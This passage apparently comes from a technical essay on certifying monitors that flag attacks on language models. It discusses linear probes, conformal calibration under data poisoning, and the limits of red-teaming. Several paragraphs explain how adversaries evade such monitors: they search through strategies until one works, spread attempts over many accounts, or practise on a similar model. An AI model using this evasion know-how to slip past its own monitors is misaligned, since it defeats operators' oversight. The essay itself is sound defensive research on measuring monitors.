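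A linear probe on activations satisfies the mathematical condition exactly, because if its direction has length 1, moving the activation by some distance changes the projection by at most that distance. But adversaries choose text, not activations, and nobody has a useful general limit on how far a change of wording moves an activation. The evidence from harmless text isn't encouraging, since rewording alone removed most of the false alarms in *False Sense of Security*.

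A limit on the share of changed examples is plausible for calibration data but not for future attacks. An operator who checks accounts and samples carefully may have good reason to believe that attackers supplied less than 0.5% of the calibration data. Among future attacks, the share could be 100%, since adversaries write all of them.

In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) assume that an attacker controls only a limited share of the calibration data. Their method divides the data into parts, calibrates on each separately and takes a vote, so each planted example can affect only one part. They prove that the result stays the same up to a certain number of planted examples, and they tested the method on image classification. For a monitor with a 1% target and parts of 2,000 conversations, just over 20 high-scoring attacks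 could control one part's threshold, so the vote protects against a few planted conversations but not a large campaign.

An operator can also calibrate on examples that have already been attacked. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that if the attacks used in calibration have a suitable strength, coverage stays close to its target over a range of attack strengths after deployment. Attacks on a language model have no single scale of strength, so an operator can't tell whether future attacks will fall within that range.

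### Red-teaming without a bound

No certificate covers attacks that a monitor misses because adversaries adapt to it, so operators have to measure detection by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get past the monitor. Red-teaming can reveal failures that a fixed test set would miss, and it tests the monitor at the threshold users will face. The results also show that a single detection rate is not very informative, because a monitor can miss far more attacks of some kinds than of others, as the Gemini probe did.

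Kloft and Laskov object to relying on such tests. They write that security properties "cannot be established experimentally", because security concerns what could happen and not only what happens on average. If a monitor catches all of 299 independent red-team attempts, the operator has 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of attempts like those. But real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from their failures. If only one strategy in 1,000 works, an adversary who tries 1,000 strategies at random has a 63% chance of finding one that does. That person can then use it every time, which raises the miss rate for their attempts from 0.1% to 100%.

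The objection is correct, but Kloft and Laskov's alternative is to analyze specific attacks mathematically under stated constraints, and for text nobody knows which constraints adversaries will respect. Red-teaming can at least prove that a weakness exists, by finding a successful attack. A long search that finds very few weaknesses, like the one on Anthropic's production system, suggests that the remaining ones take effort to find.

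Searching for a strategy that evades the monitor can also expose an adversary, because each attempt may trigger an alarm. An operator who reviews accounts after several alarms may stop the adversary before they find a strategy that works. Such reviews fail against someone who spreads the attempts over many accounts or practises on a similar model elsewhere.

An operator should therefore publish the detection rate for each kind of attack next to the certified false alarm rate, both for the same threshold, and report how many people attempted the attacks, for how long and for what rewards. If the operator later raises the threshold to avoid flagging distressed users, rescoring the recorded attacks gives a quick estimate of the new detection rate. That estimate is probably too high, because the red-teamers were working against the old threshold and might have gone further against the new one.
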